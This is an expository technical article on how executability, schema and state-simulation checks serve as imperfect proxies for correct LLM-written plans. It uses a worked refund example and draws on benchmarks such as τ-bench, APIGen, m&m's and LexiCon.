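# Executability and tool-consistency checks as proxies for correct plans from language models

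## What is the difference between a plan that runs and a plan that is right?

Executability and tool-consistency checks are automatic tests for the plans that language models write. A plan is the sequence of steps a model proposes or carries out to do a job, such as refunding an order, rebooking a flight, or moving a simulated robot around a kitchen. The model may write the plan as program code, as a list of calls to existing software, or in a formal language made for planning problems. Automatic tests can check with little effort whether the code runs, whether the calls match the software they are meant for, and whether each step is possible when its turn comes. A plan can pass all these tests and still not do what the user asked. Checking that takes more effort, and it is an open question how far the automatic tests can substitute for it.

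### Tools, schemas and the state record

A tool is a function that a developer lets the model call, such as one that looks up an order or refunds a payment. The model usually works from a declaration of the function, called the tool schema, rather than its code. The schema gives the function's name, its arguments and their types, and often the type of what it returns. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software, a tool definition has a name, a plain-language description, an input schema and an optional output schema. A tool-consistency check compares the model's calls with these declarations. A call passes if the tool exists, the arguments fit the schema, and any value it takes from an earlier step is available by then.

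To check steps against the environment that tools act on, a program needs a structured description of that environment, called the state record. This may be a database, a list of facts, or a map of the objects in a room. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents (models that act through tools) in an invented shop whose databases hold 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. One of the shop's tools exchanges items in an order. It returns an error if the order doesn't exist, and a different error if the order's status is anything other than "delivered". It then checks that the items belong to the order, that the replacements are in stock, and that a customer who pays by gift card has enough on the card to cover the difference in price. All of these checks test preconditions, which are facts that must hold in the state record before a step can go ahead. If they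 all hold, the tool changes the order's status to "exchange requested" and stores the details. Those changes are the step's effects.

A tool enforces only the preconditions that someone has written into it. The same shop requires the agent to get an explicit yes from the customer before any exchange, but the function doesn't check for this. Some such omissions are deliberate. In the airline half of the benchmark, the number of free bags depends on the passenger's membership and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, because Yao and colleagues wanted to give agents the freedom they would have in a real job. A booking that breaks the baggage rule is therefore recorded in the same way as a valid one.

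### Executable, valid, intended

Researchers in automated planning had a definition of a good plan long before language models wrote any. In the classical form, which goes back to the STRIPS planner of 1971, a state is a set of facts. An action has preconditions and two lists of effects, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, write the state that results from taking action a in state s as

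(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

An action changes the state s by removing the facts it deletes and then adding the new ones. If its preconditions do not hold in s, the result is undefined and the action cannot happen. For example, opening a fridge deletes the fact that the fridge is closed and adds the fact that it is open. Grabbing the milk requires an open fridge. If the fridge starts closed, the plan "open, grab" works, but "grab, open" stops at its first step even though it contains the same two actions.

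Let the plan be a sequence of actions a1, …, aT, starting from a state s0. Each action turns the current state into the next, so a1 leads to s1 and so on up to sT. The plan is executable if every action is applicable in the state left by the action before it. It is valid if it is executable and the final state sT satisfies the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses these standard definitions. Only validity depends on the goal, so one can test whether a plan is executable without knowing the goal.

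The definition carries over to tool calls with little change. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a call as executable if the tool is available, the arguments conform to its schema, the explicit preconditions hold in the current state, and any values the call refers to are present and of the right type. A sequence of calls is executable if each call is executable in the state produced by the earlier ones, and again the definition does not require the sequence to reach the goal.

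In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) had language models write programs for a simulated household. They observed that a program that makes the agent wander around the house is highly executable but mostly not correct. Conversely, the instructions that people write for other people are probably correct, but a simulator can't run them because people tend to leave out steps such as opening the fridge. Huang and colleagues scored executability and correctness separately, so a plan could count as correct even if it couldn't run. A stricter definition, which is more practical for software that acts on a user's behalf, counts a plan as correct only if it does what the user asked, which means it must also run.

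Even a valid plan may fail the stricter standard, because validity depends on the stated goal. Sikes and Sreedharan use a definition from earlier work by Mechergui and Sreedharan, in which a stated goal G is misaligned if some sequence of actions ends in a state that contains G but not all of G\*, the full set of things the person wants to be true at the end. Their example is a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot picks the shortest plan and pays immediately from the checking account, which triggers overdraft fees. The plan is valid because it pays the rent, but it leaves the customer worse off.

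The definition concerns only the goal. A planner with a misaligned goal may still produce a plan that the person is happy with, but it has no reason to prefer that plan.

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) reports a similar case from actual experiments. A user's request required two trucks to drive to their targets in parallel, and the language model first split the job into two parallel subtasks. A separate program, which computes vehicle movements that obey formal constraints, then reported a risk of collision. In some runs, the model repaired the plan by sending one truck after the other. The new plan was safe and executable, and the second program reported no further problems, but the trucks no longer drove in parallel. The researchers counted such runs as failures, which they could do only because they checked the plans against the original request.

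Barry Boehm drew a similar distinction for software in 1984, between building the product right and building the right product. He called the second "validation", but in the planning literature a "valid" plan meets a written goal and may still be the wrong plan for the person who wanted it.

### A refund that runs and goes wrong

Consider an invented case. A customer of an online shop has three orders: A17 from 3 March for $80, A22 from 9 May for $35, and A31 from 2 June for $64. The customer asks for a refund of the latest order over $50. The model has one tool that lists a customer's orders and another that refunds an order, given its number. It writes this:

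```
orders = list_orders(customer_id="C12")
large = [o for o in orders if o["total"] > 50]
refund_order(order_id=large[0]["id"])
```

The shop's software lists orders oldest first. The filter drops A22 and leaves [A17, A31]. The last line takes the first order, A17, so the shop refunds $80 for an order from March instead of the $64 the customer wanted for the one from June.

The plan passes every check. The code runs without an error, and both tools exist. The refund tool requires a string and gets one that an earlier step returned. A17 is in the state record, and the shop's rules allow a refund on it. Refunding A17 is a reasonable step in itself, since another customer might have asked for it. The three lines of code are also fine in themselves, since they would refund A31 if the shop's software returned the newest order first. A schema will normally record that the tool returns a list of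 orders, but it may well leave out how the list is sorted.

Whether this plan is valid depends on how the goal is written. If the goal is "A31 has been refunded", the plan is executable but not valid, because the final state does not satisfy the goal. If a developer loosely wrote "an order over $50 has been refunded", the plan is valid but the goal is misaligned. Even the more specific goal can allow mistakes, because classical planning states goals as a list of facts that the final state must contain, with no limit on what else it may contain. A plan that refunds both A17 and A31 therefore satisfies "A31 has been refunded", even though the shop loses another $80.

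It is easy to write a goal that a wrong plan can meet. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a set of tests for a refund conversation. One test checks for a refund with the status "processed", and another requires a call to the refund tool for at most $100. An $80 refund of the wrong order would meet both conditions, though the sketch is only meant to show the kinds of test available.

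Calls that fit the schema but carry a wrong value are also common in practice. *Agent Seer* (2026) describes a system that generates tool-use scenarios from the tools' specifications. The calls in these scenarios nearly always had the right argument names and types, but only 42% of the records got a perfect score for their arguments. The worst fault was an inaccurate value in 223 of the failing records, a wrong type in 31 and a wrong name in 11. A schema check can catch wrong types and names, but it can do little about a well-formed value that is false.

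### Why anyone uses the checks

People rely on a test that lets A17 through mostly because a better test is hard to come by. To establish that A31 was the right order, somebody has to work out the answer first. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys 694 publications on the subject from 1978 to 2012. The least demanding kind of oracle it describes is the implicit one, which detects only "obvious" faults such as a crash. An executability check goes somewhat further, since it also uses the preconditions that the tools' developers have written down, but it has the same main advantage of working on a task that nobody has solved yet.

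Checking that a plan is right takes a lot of work. Yao and colleagues compare the shop's database at the end of each conversation with a goal state that a person has annotated. This is fair only if each task allows a single outcome, so they wrote the instructions by hand, watched a model attempt them, and revised the wording until they could find no ambiguity. They ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times to do this. Huang and colleagues thought it impractical to compute a reliable measure of correctness for open-ended household tasks, so they paid people to judge the plans. A shop with live customers can't annotate a goal state or have people judge the plan before each refund, and if its staff had already worked out which order to refund, they would have little need for the model's plan.

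A reference answer can also be too narrow. Many tasks permit several sequences of calls, and a test that requires one particular sequence will penalize the others. Rezaeian and colleagues give this as a reason for testing executability, which credits any sequence that the environment accepts. Their scorer doesn't use a language model as a judge, and it returns the same result each time on the same run. Anthropic lists similar advantages for tests written as code, which it describes as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug. It says that a model used as a judge costs more and can change its verdict between runs.

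Ease of debugging deserves more weight than it usually gets. When a task fails, a developer knows only that something went wrong, but a failed precondition comes with a step number and a cause. Rezaeian and colleagues label the first bad call in a run with one of five causes, including a schema failure, a precondition failure and a faulty dependency on an earlier step. The model can use this information too. The Model Context Protocol advises developers to pass errors such as a wrongly formatted date back to the model so that it can correct the call and try again, but the refund example produces no such error message.

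### The precision of a check

The useful number for somebody holding a plan that has passed is the share of passing plans that are correct. This is the precision of the check, P(correct | pass). It is easy to confuse with P(pass | correct), the share of correct plans that pass, which may be 100% for a check that is almost worthless. (A check that passes everything achieves it.)

The two are related by Bayes' rule. The probability that a plan is both correct and passing equals P(correct | pass) × P(pass), and it also equals P(pass | correct) × P(correct). Setting these equal and dividing by P(pass) gives

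P(correct | pass) = P(pass | correct) × P(correct) / P(pass)

If the check never rejects a correct plan, then P(pass | correct) is 1 and the formula shrinks to

P(correct | pass) = P(correct) / P(pass)

In Barr and colleagues' terms, a check is complete if it accepts everything that is right, and sound if it accepts only what is right. A sound check therefore has a precision of 1. Executability checks are nearly complete when the state record is accurate and a correct plan has to run from start to finish, but nothing in how they are built makes them sound.

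Suppose a model writes 1,000 plans and 600 of them are correct. All 600 run. Of the 400 wrong plans, 200 break a precondition or call a tool that does not exist, and the other 200 run without errors, like the refund of A17. Then 800 plans pass the check, so P(correct) is 0.6, P(pass) is 0.8, and the precision is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A plan that passes is therefore correct 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a plan picked at random from all 1,000.

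What drives the result is the fate of the wrong plans. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, brings this out by splitting the denominator. Let p be the share of plans that are correct, t the probability that a correct plan passes, and f the probability that a wrong one does. The precision is then

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

In the example, t is 1, p is 0.6 and f is 0.5. If the model learns to write tidier code without getting better at the tasks, so that 360 of the 400 wrong plans run, the pass rate rises from 80% to 96%. That looks like progress, but precision falls to 62.5%. Precision also depends on the tasks and the model, because easier tasks or a better model would change p and quite possibly f. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, use the same conditional probability for code that passes unit tests, and call wrong solutions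 that pass "false positives".

The short formula calculates precision by dividing the success rate by the executability rate, which is convenient because researchers often publish both for the same set of plans. But it works only if every correct plan passed the check, and automatic tests sometimes reject good work. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in a successor to τ-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the user better off than the expected answer. That test judged the result, but an executability check can also wrongly reject a correct plan, for example when its state record is out of date. The short formula then overstates the precision because it assumes that P(pass | correct) is 1 when the true value is lower. If the check in the example had wrongly rejected 60 of the 600 correct plans, 740 plans would have passed. Dividing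 the success rate by the pass rate would give 81%, but only 540 of the 740 plans that passed, or 73%, would be correct.

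## How are runnable code and correct function signatures checked?

The least demanding tests of a plan need only its text. Others also need the tools' schemas, and the most demanding ones run the plan. The table lists six tests, roughly from least to most demanding, each with a change that would make the refund plan fail it. The unchanged plan passes all six but refunds order A17 instead of A31.

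| Check | A change that makes the refund plan fail |
|---|---|
| Parsing | The last line loses its closing bracket |
| Function names | The last line calls `refund_latest_order`, which the shop does not have |
| Arguments | The last line passes `id=` where the schema requires `order_id=` |
| Types | The last line passes the number 17 instead of a string |
| References | The last line reads from `recent`, which no earlier line creates |
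| Execution | The customer has no order over $50, so `large` is empty and `large[0]` causes an error |

### From text to a valid call

A parser turns the model's text into a structure that a program can inspect. For code, this is an abstract syntax tree, in which each function call is a node with the function's name and arguments attached. For JSON, the text format models usually use for tool calls, it is a set of named fields. Parsing catches missing brackets and output that is cut off partway, but it doesn't catch calls to functions that don't exist, because an invented name parses as well as a real one.

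The next three checks compare the parsed call with the schemas. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Try, Check and Retry*, write them as a single formula. Their method is for models that have to choose from a long list of tools. It splits the list into groups and has the model attempt the task with each group separately. The output o_j for group S_j is either a tool with its arguments or nothing, written ∅. A rule-based validator F then decides whether the output counts:

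I(o_j) = 1 if o_j ≠ ∅ and F(o_j, Schema(S_j)) holds, and 0 otherwise

F holds if the function is in the defined set of tools, the argument names match the declared ones, every required argument is present, and each value has the declared type, such as string, integer or boolean.

The refund plan's last call, with "A17" as the order number, meets all three conditions, so the result is 1. It would also be 1 for "A31", and for "A99", which is not an existing order. The formula includes the model's output and the schema but not the user's request, so the result doesn't depend on what the user asked for.

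A model that gets a group of irrelevant tools may still write a well-formed call to one of them, so Chen and colleagues collect the tools from all the surviving calls and have the model choose again from this shorter list. With 20 candidate tools, the procedure raised the average score of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 29.5% to 54.6% on two benchmarks. The grouping and the second attempt contributed to that gain, so it doesn't measure the validator's effect alone.

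One of the two benchmarks was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which ranks models by their tool calls. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* describes a method that checks calls through their syntax trees and scales easily to thousands of functions. The method covers function names, required parameters and types, but Chen and colleagues report an exact-match score, so a call with a wrong value loses the point. Exact matching requires reference answers, which the benchmark has.

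The leaderboard still uses this check but has since added more tests. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the project's software page, lists four versions. The first checked syntax trees, and the second added examples from companies and open-source contributors. The third added tasks with several turns and an evaluation for them based on the state of the services. The fourth covers web search, memory and sensitivity to format. LLM Reference, a site that records benchmark results, gives GLM-4.6's April 2026 scores as 87.6% on the original single-turn syntax-tree tests and 68.0% on tasks with several turns. The gap shows that a high score on single calls is a poor guide to the score on whole tasks, but it doesn't measure what the syntax-tree check misses, because the longer tasks are harder and are scored differently.

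### What constrained decoding guarantees

A developer can also use constrained decoding to stop the model from writing a call that breaks the schema. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, a program blocks any token that would make it impossible for the output to fit the schema. If an argument has to be an integer, for example, the model cannot start it with a quotation mark.

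OpenAI introduced the feature in 2024 as Structured Outputs. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that a new model with the feature scored 100% on OpenAI's tests of complicated schemas, while an older model scored less than 40%. In its current guide, *Structured outputs*, OpenAI promises that the model will not omit a required field or invent a value for a field with a fixed list of options. Anthropic makes a similar promise for tool names and inputs in its own *Structured outputs*. Its examples of faults are missing fields and incompatible types, such as the text "2" instead of the number 2.

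OpenAI warns that the model may still refuse a request for safety reasons or reach its length limit before completing the output. The feature also supports only part of the JSON Schema standard, so developers have to check any unsupported rules they need separately.

None of this constrains a value beyond what the schema requires. BoundaryML's *Structured outputs create false confidence* gives the example of a shop receipt for 0.46 units of bananas. With Structured Outputs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 returned well-formed data with a quantity of 1. BoundaryML, which makes a rival tool, says the same model got the quantity right when it wrote freely. One receipt is weak evidence that constraints make models less accurate, but a schema that accepts any number will accept both quantities. Similarly, the refund plan's schema would still accept A17 even if a developer limited order_id to the customer's own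 three orders.

Constrained decoding also makes a schema check less informative. If it forces every call to fit the schema, then P(pass) is 1 and the precision of the check equals P(correct), so passing the check doesn't make a plan any more likely to be correct.

### Values passed from step to step

A plan with several steps can also fail because a step needs something that no earlier step supplied. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this in workflows, which are written descriptions of the steps an agent should follow. It translates each workflow into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The first layer of the system records which variables each step reads and writes. It flags a step if it reads a variable that is not an initial input and that no earlier step leading to the current one has written.

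The refund plan passes this test because the first line creates `orders` and the second creates `large`. The check establishes that a value will exist, but it gives little evidence of whether that value is the one the user meant.

Wang and colleagues note that advanced models now seldom make structural mistakes, so simply checking a workflow's form has become less useful. In their second, more demanding layer of checking, a language model annotates each step with what it needs and what it should deliver, and Lean tests whether earlier steps supply each need. In one software-repair workflow, every step ran without access to the conversation before it, yet the step that verified the repair relied on evidence from the step that made it. A reader could easily miss this because the instructions referred to the earlier work as if it were available.

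Wang and colleagues tested whether the second layer mattered by comparing workflows that had all passed the workflow language's own checker. On 50 hard software problems, five models solved an average of 58% with workflows that also passed the second layer and 43% with workflows that failed it. The comparison used only three workflows of each kind. It suggests that a well-connected workflow helps but doesn't guarantee a solution.

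Two steps can also be in the right order but pass incompatible data. In *MCPGen*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 100 automation projects built with the Model Context Protocol. In one case, two tools were each valid, but the model had connected them wrongly, and the software running the workflow rejected the data passed between them. The refund plan would have a similar fault if its last line passed `large[0]` instead of `large[0]["id"]`. Both tools would work and the variable would exist, but the refund tool would receive a whole order record instead of the string it needs. A checker could find this fault before the run only if the first tool's schema described the records it returns, and the protocol makes output schemas optional.

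Such faults were common in MCPGen's hardest task, which gave each model the first half of a workflow and required it to write the rest, along with a program to run it. Of the 1,100 attempts, 828 failed to run. Yang and colleagues had error traces for 743 of these, and in 237 (32%) the workflow called a tool with arguments that violated its schema. That is more than a fifth of all attempts. Another 184 traces showed syntax or import errors, and 119 showed type errors. They assigned these labels with automatic rules, so the labels are only a rough guide to the causes.

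These results conflict less with the remark about advanced models than they may seem to, because the models had one attempt each and could not run their code, and the group included small models such as GPT-4o-mini. Constrained decoding would not have prevented all the errors, because a model that builds a workflow often writes a reference to a value that will exist only when the workflow runs, and a well-formed reference may turn out to hold a value of the wrong type.

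Yang and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence that models struggle to join tools, though it is weaker than the error traces. They had the models write individual tools, and 63.8% of the best model's tools passed their own tests. When they put all of a model's tools into the projects together, at most 45% of projects passed. The project figure would be lower than the tool figure even if every connection were perfect, because a project uses about nine tools. If each tool had a 63.8% chance of working, independently of the rest, all nine would work less than 2% of the time. The 45% figure is much higher than that, which suggests that the faulty tools were concentrated in certain projects, or that the project tests missed some of the faults.

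### Why a plan needs both a reading and a run

Running a plan shows things that depend on actual values, such as whether `large` is empty. It also triggers checks of any preconditions that the tools enforce. Trial runs usually take place in a sandbox, an environment cut off from live systems, because running the refund plan in the real shop would pay out $80.

A sandbox needs substitutes for the services it cuts off. MCPGen uses stand-ins with fixed responses for web search, payments and other outside services. The fixed responses make the tests repeatable but, as Yang and colleagues note, leave out login problems, request limits and network failures. Substitutes can also hide mistakes. If a developer had listed the sandbox's orders newest first, the refund plan would pick the right order in the sandbox but the wrong one in the real shop.

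Running code tests only the lines that execute. Suppose the refund plan had an extra branch for customers without a large order, and that branch called an invented function, `offer_voucher`. A trial with customer C12 would never reach that branch, but a static check, which examines code without running it, would find the invented name. However, the static check cannot determine what `large` will contain for a given customer.

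In some software, even a line that runs can call a function that does not exist. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting*, built an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software through a Python library called PyAether. The library's functions wrap code from another language, and importing the library makes all of its names available, whether or not a working function exists for each one. An agent could therefore call a nonexistent function, test its script without getting an error, and then fail a hidden test that used that part of the script. The same could happen when it passed an ordinary Python value where the library needed one of its own wrapped types.

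Liu, Tong and colleagues added a static checker that runs after the agent's own test and before it submits the script. The checker parses the code into a syntax tree, extracts the library calls and looks for four kinds of misuse:

- functions that the library does not have
- wrong argument names
- ordinary Python values where the library requires its own types
- code that catches an error and silently discards it

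The last kind matters because it makes a failed run look successful. If the refund plan wrapped its final line in code that ignored errors, it would finish without reporting an error even when the shop had refused the refund.

On 158 scripting tasks, the checker raised the share of scripts that passed the hidden test from 81.0% to 87.3%, or about ten more tasks. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The checker flagged none of the 158 reference solutions, which suggests that it seldom rejects correct work, at least on tasks like these.

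The improved system, which also had better search and advice from human developers, still failed 111 times across five models. In 54% of these failures, the script reached the hidden test without an uncaught API or type error but then produced a wrong result. The checker doesn't detect such faults because it checks only for misuse of the library.

### APIGen: counting the calls that run but miss the request

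*APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) applied three stages of checking to about 160,000 machine-written examples, to keep only good ones as training data for models that call tools. It recorded how many examples failed at each stage, which gives an early estimate of the errors that running the code does not detect.

The process began with 3,673 working tools, 3,539 of them web services and 134 Python functions. For each example, a program sampled one or more tools and showed a language model their descriptions, along with some sample requests and answers. The model then wrote a new user request and the tool calls that would answer it.

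The format stage discarded output that did not parse as JSON or lacked the required fields. It also removed calls that used functions or arguments missing from the tools' descriptions. The execution stage ran the remaining calls and dropped any that failed. Python functions ran in a separate process, and web services were called over the network. Typical failures were missing arguments, wrong types, invalid values and timeouts.

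In the semantic stage, another language model received the request, the available functions, the calls and their results. It had to check whether the calls suited the request, whether there were the right number of them, and whether the results were relevant. The model was supposed to reject the calls if, say, the request had several parts and the results addressed only one.

Liu, Hoang and colleagues ran four models through this process, with a target of 40,000 examples each. The last column below shows the share of successfully run examples that then failed the semantic stage.

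| Model that wrote the examples | Failed format | Failed execution | Ran, then failed semantic stage | Passed all three | Share of running examples that failed semantic stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 | 32% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 | 6% |

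(The Mixtral-8x7B row adds up to 39,000, so one of its figures is probably wrong, but the share would be about a third in any case.)

Among the examples that ran, 2,165 of 35,824 from DeepSeek-V2-Chat failed the semantic stage, compared with 6,424 of 20,193 from DeepSeek-Coder-33B. Passing the same execution check on the same collection of tools was therefore much better evidence of a good call from DeepSeek-V2-Chat than from DeepSeek-Coder-33B, which is consistent with the formula for precision.

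The last column isn't a true error rate, because the judge was a language model and could wrongly accept or reject examples. It also had to reject results that contained error messages, so some of its rejections were failed runs that the execution stage had missed. Three people inspected 600 of the examples that passed all three stages and found issues in 28 (4.7%), such as inaccurate values or too many calls. Liu, Hoang and colleagues call these issues minor, but an inaccurate value is the only thing wrong with the refund of A17.

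Mixtral-8x22B and DeepSeek-V2-Chat, the models whose examples went into the released data, together wrote 69,071 examples that ran. The judge rejected 9,028 of these. If all its rejections were right and 4.7% of the remaining 60,043 were also flawed, about 17% of the examples that ran would be flawed, and the precision of the execution check would be about 83%.

That figure probably overstates how well the check tests plans. Each model wrote both the request and the answer, and it is easier to match a request one has written oneself. The examples were also single exchanges. When a request needed several calls, the model wrote them all before any tool returned a result, so the examples involved little of the value-passing between steps that caused problems in MCPGen.

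### What happens when the planner sees the errors

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *m&m's*, tested how much models benefit from receiving the results of these checks and revising their plans. The 882 tasks in their benchmark involve text, images and sound, and most need three tools from a set of 33. One task is to identify a piece of clothing in a picture and look it up on Wikipedia. Ten models wrote plans and revised them after one or more kinds of feedback.

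Parsing feedback flagged text that could not be parsed. Verification feedback flagged nonexistent tools, wrong argument names, and tools that could not accept the previous tool's output. Execution feedback contained the run's output or error message.

Ma and colleagues measured the pass rate, which is the share of plans that ran without an error, and the share of plans whose list of tools matched that of a human-verified reference plan. The next table shows both rates for models that wrote the whole plan at once, first with parsing feedback alone and then with verification feedback added.

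| Model | Plans that ran, parsing only | Plans that ran, with verification | Tools matched, parsing only | Tools matched, with verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28.2% | 46.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 38.1% | 68.0% | 11.9% | 13.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 75.7% | 86.1% | 45.8% | 45.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 77.3% | 90.6% | 41.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.5% | 96.2% | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | 97.7% | 98.9% | 70.6% | 69.5% |

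Feedback made many more plans run, but it hardly changed how many used the right tools. Ma and colleagues point out that neither verification nor execution feedback contains useful information about whether the tools were the right ones. Feedback sometimes made the choice of tools worse, because a model told to fix one faulty part replaced or removed a correct tool elsewhere.

Matching plans against a reference ignores argument values and penalizes some plans that would have worked, although counting known alternatives added less than five percentage points. Ma and colleagues therefore also compared results automatically on 210 tasks with predictable outputs. Feedback improved the weaker models' results, in some cases by more than ten points. This makes sense because a plan with the right tools but a misspelt argument produces nothing until the spelling is corrected. GPT-4 had less to gain,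 since nearly all its plans ran anyway. When people judged its results on 85 tasks, they accepted 70% with parsing feedback alone and 64% with all three kinds of feedback, a difference too small to mean much on so few tasks.

Verification messages helped the models get argument names right more than execution errors did, because they showed exactly where the fault was, while raw error messages were often obscure. Python plans ran successfully much less often than JSON plans, even though the models chose tools about equally well in both formats. A common fault in the Python plans was failing to access an earlier tool's output.

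Some models planned one step at a time and received a message after each step. After a message that verification or execution had succeeded, they tended to stop, even if they had not done everything the user asked for.

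## How is a plan checked against a record of the environment?

A program can check a plan without a sandbox by simulating it on the state record. It needs a list of each action's preconditions and effects to do this.

### Stepping through the plan

The procedure is a short loop:

1. Copy the state record, so that the simulation changes nothing real.
2. Take the next step of the plan and test its preconditions in the copy. If one of them does not hold, report it and stop.
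3. Otherwise, apply the step's effects to the copy.
4. Return to step 2 until the plan has no steps left. A plan that gets this far is executable.
5. If someone has written down a goal, test whether the final copy satisfies it. If it does, the plan is valid.

The refund plan goes through the loop as follows.

| Step | Preconditions | Do they hold? | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the orders of customer C12 | C12 exists | Yes | The list becomes available to later steps |
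| Keep orders over $50 | The list is available | Yes | `large` contains A17 and A31 |
| Refund A17 | A17 exists, and the shop's rules allow a refund on it | Yes | A17 is refunded |

No step fails, so the plan is executable. The loop never compares A17 with A31 because no precondition depends on which order is newer. If no goal is written down, the check ends after the last step.

Such a checker can be small. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes one for simulated household robots, written in about 250 lines of Python. Its state record has five fields: where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. Checking a plan takes about 0.008 milliseconds and no calls to a language model. Across four models and 38 tasks, the checker blocked 206 actions that would have broken a precondition. When it was added to a planner with no other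 safeguards, the simulator accepted almost 11 percentage points more of the planner's steps.

Bui and colleagues also tried the checker on an outside benchmark of 305 household tasks, which has its own simulator and scoring. The checker raised the executability of two small models' plans by just under four points but did not change their correctness. They conclude that the checker improves the validity of plans, by which they mean that every precondition holds, but does not help the model understand the goal.

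The goal test in step 5 can be faulty. Bui and colleagues tried an automatic goal checker that gave their reference plans a score of only 8%, so they had two people judge a sample of 72 results instead.

Some checkers continue after a failed precondition. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) describes one that logs the error and simulates the remaining steps to give the model as much feedback as possible. In one of its examples, a plan puts a candle into a gift basket without opening the basket first. The checker records the error, but the plan may still satisfy part of the goal. A good goal score from such a checker therefore shows that the plan could run only if the error log is also empty. Stopping at the first error gives less feedback but shows how far the plan runs before it fails.

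Other checkers detect more than failed preconditions. The one in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) works out the logical consequences of each step and rejects the plan if any object ends up in a state the checker's rules define as unsafe. *SIMMER* (2026) tracks changes that don't prevent any step from being carried out, such as contamination spreading through a kitchen.

### LexiCon's verifier and its repairs

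The loop tests the goal only at the end, so it can miss violations of rules about what happens along the way. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra et al., 2025) is a benchmark built around such rules. In one problem, an agent moves through a grid of rooms to reach a red ball, which takes four actions without constraints. LexiCon adds three constraints. A green door must stay locked throughout, the agent must visit room 1 at some point, and a purple box must be in room 3 at some point after that visit. With these constraints, the shortest plan takes 14 actions.

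Before checking plans, LexiCon rewrites the problem into an equivalent one without separate constraints. The verifier runs the loop on this rewritten problem, so an action that would break a constraint fails in the simulation, as it would with an unmet precondition. If the plan reaches the goal, the verifier also compares its length with that of the shortest possible plan and labels it optimal or suboptimal.

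Three models' plans for the red-ball problem failed in different ways. The plan from OpenAI's o3 called for picking up the purple box without facing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's plan called for dropping an object while facing a door, but dropping requires an empty space. DeepSeek R1's plan did not follow the rule about taking the box to room 3, which is a constraint and would not appear in an ordinary list of preconditions.

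LexiCon's verifier also repairs plans. Before simulating a step, it checks whether the model wrote the action in the required format. If not, it replaces the action with the legal one at the smallest edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This suits a benchmark meant to measure planning rather than formatting, but the verifier may then judge a plan that the model did not write.

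Suppose a similar repair worked on order numbers, and the model had miscopied A17 as A71. The shop has no order A71, so the real tool would return an error. But A71 is one character away from A31 and two from A17, so the repair would choose A31, and the check would report that the plan refunds the right order. A repair can also turn a harmless slip into a wrong action, causing the check to fail a plan whose meaning was clear.

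The need for repair varied widely between models. On problems with ten constraints, 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's plans for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, had at least one action that did not fit the format. For GPT-5, the share did not exceed 3% in any of the five environments. Mantenoglou and colleagues write that Gemini 2.5 Pro's plans conformed in almost all cases, but their figures show that 70% to 81% of its plans for household tasks did not. A repaired plan that reaches the goal counts as a success, so the success rates of some models depend partly on the repairs.

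### Facts, rooms and databases

In a planning benchmark such as LexiCon, the state record is a list of facts that completely defines the environment. For example, the green door is locked if the list contains that fact. Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, relied on the same property when they used VAL, an established plan validator, to check every state change in a model's plan. They assumed that the state is fully observable, which is true by design in the puzzles they used.

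A robot in a real room has to build its record from what its sensors pick up. This record is usually a scene graph, which lists objects and the relations between them, such as a mug on top of a table. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) turns a scene graph into a simulated room where a plan can be tried out. It finds or generates a 3D model of each object and places it where the robot's camera located the original. A language model then determines what the robot can do with each object, such as open it, slice it or switch it on.

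Gauthier and colleagues wrote the preconditions by hand for a robot with one arm. To open something, for example, the robot must be nearby and have its hand free. A plan to pick up a mug and then open the fridge therefore fails, although most people would do it in that order. The rest of the record depends on guesses by software. If the language model didn't mark a cooler as something that opens, the simulation would reject a good plan to put food in it.

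PerceptTwin adds another language model as a judge to assess the outcome. The judge receives the request and a list of what changed during the simulation. In one case, the robot was supposed to put a bell pepper in the cooler, and the judge reported that the pepper was still on top of the cooler.

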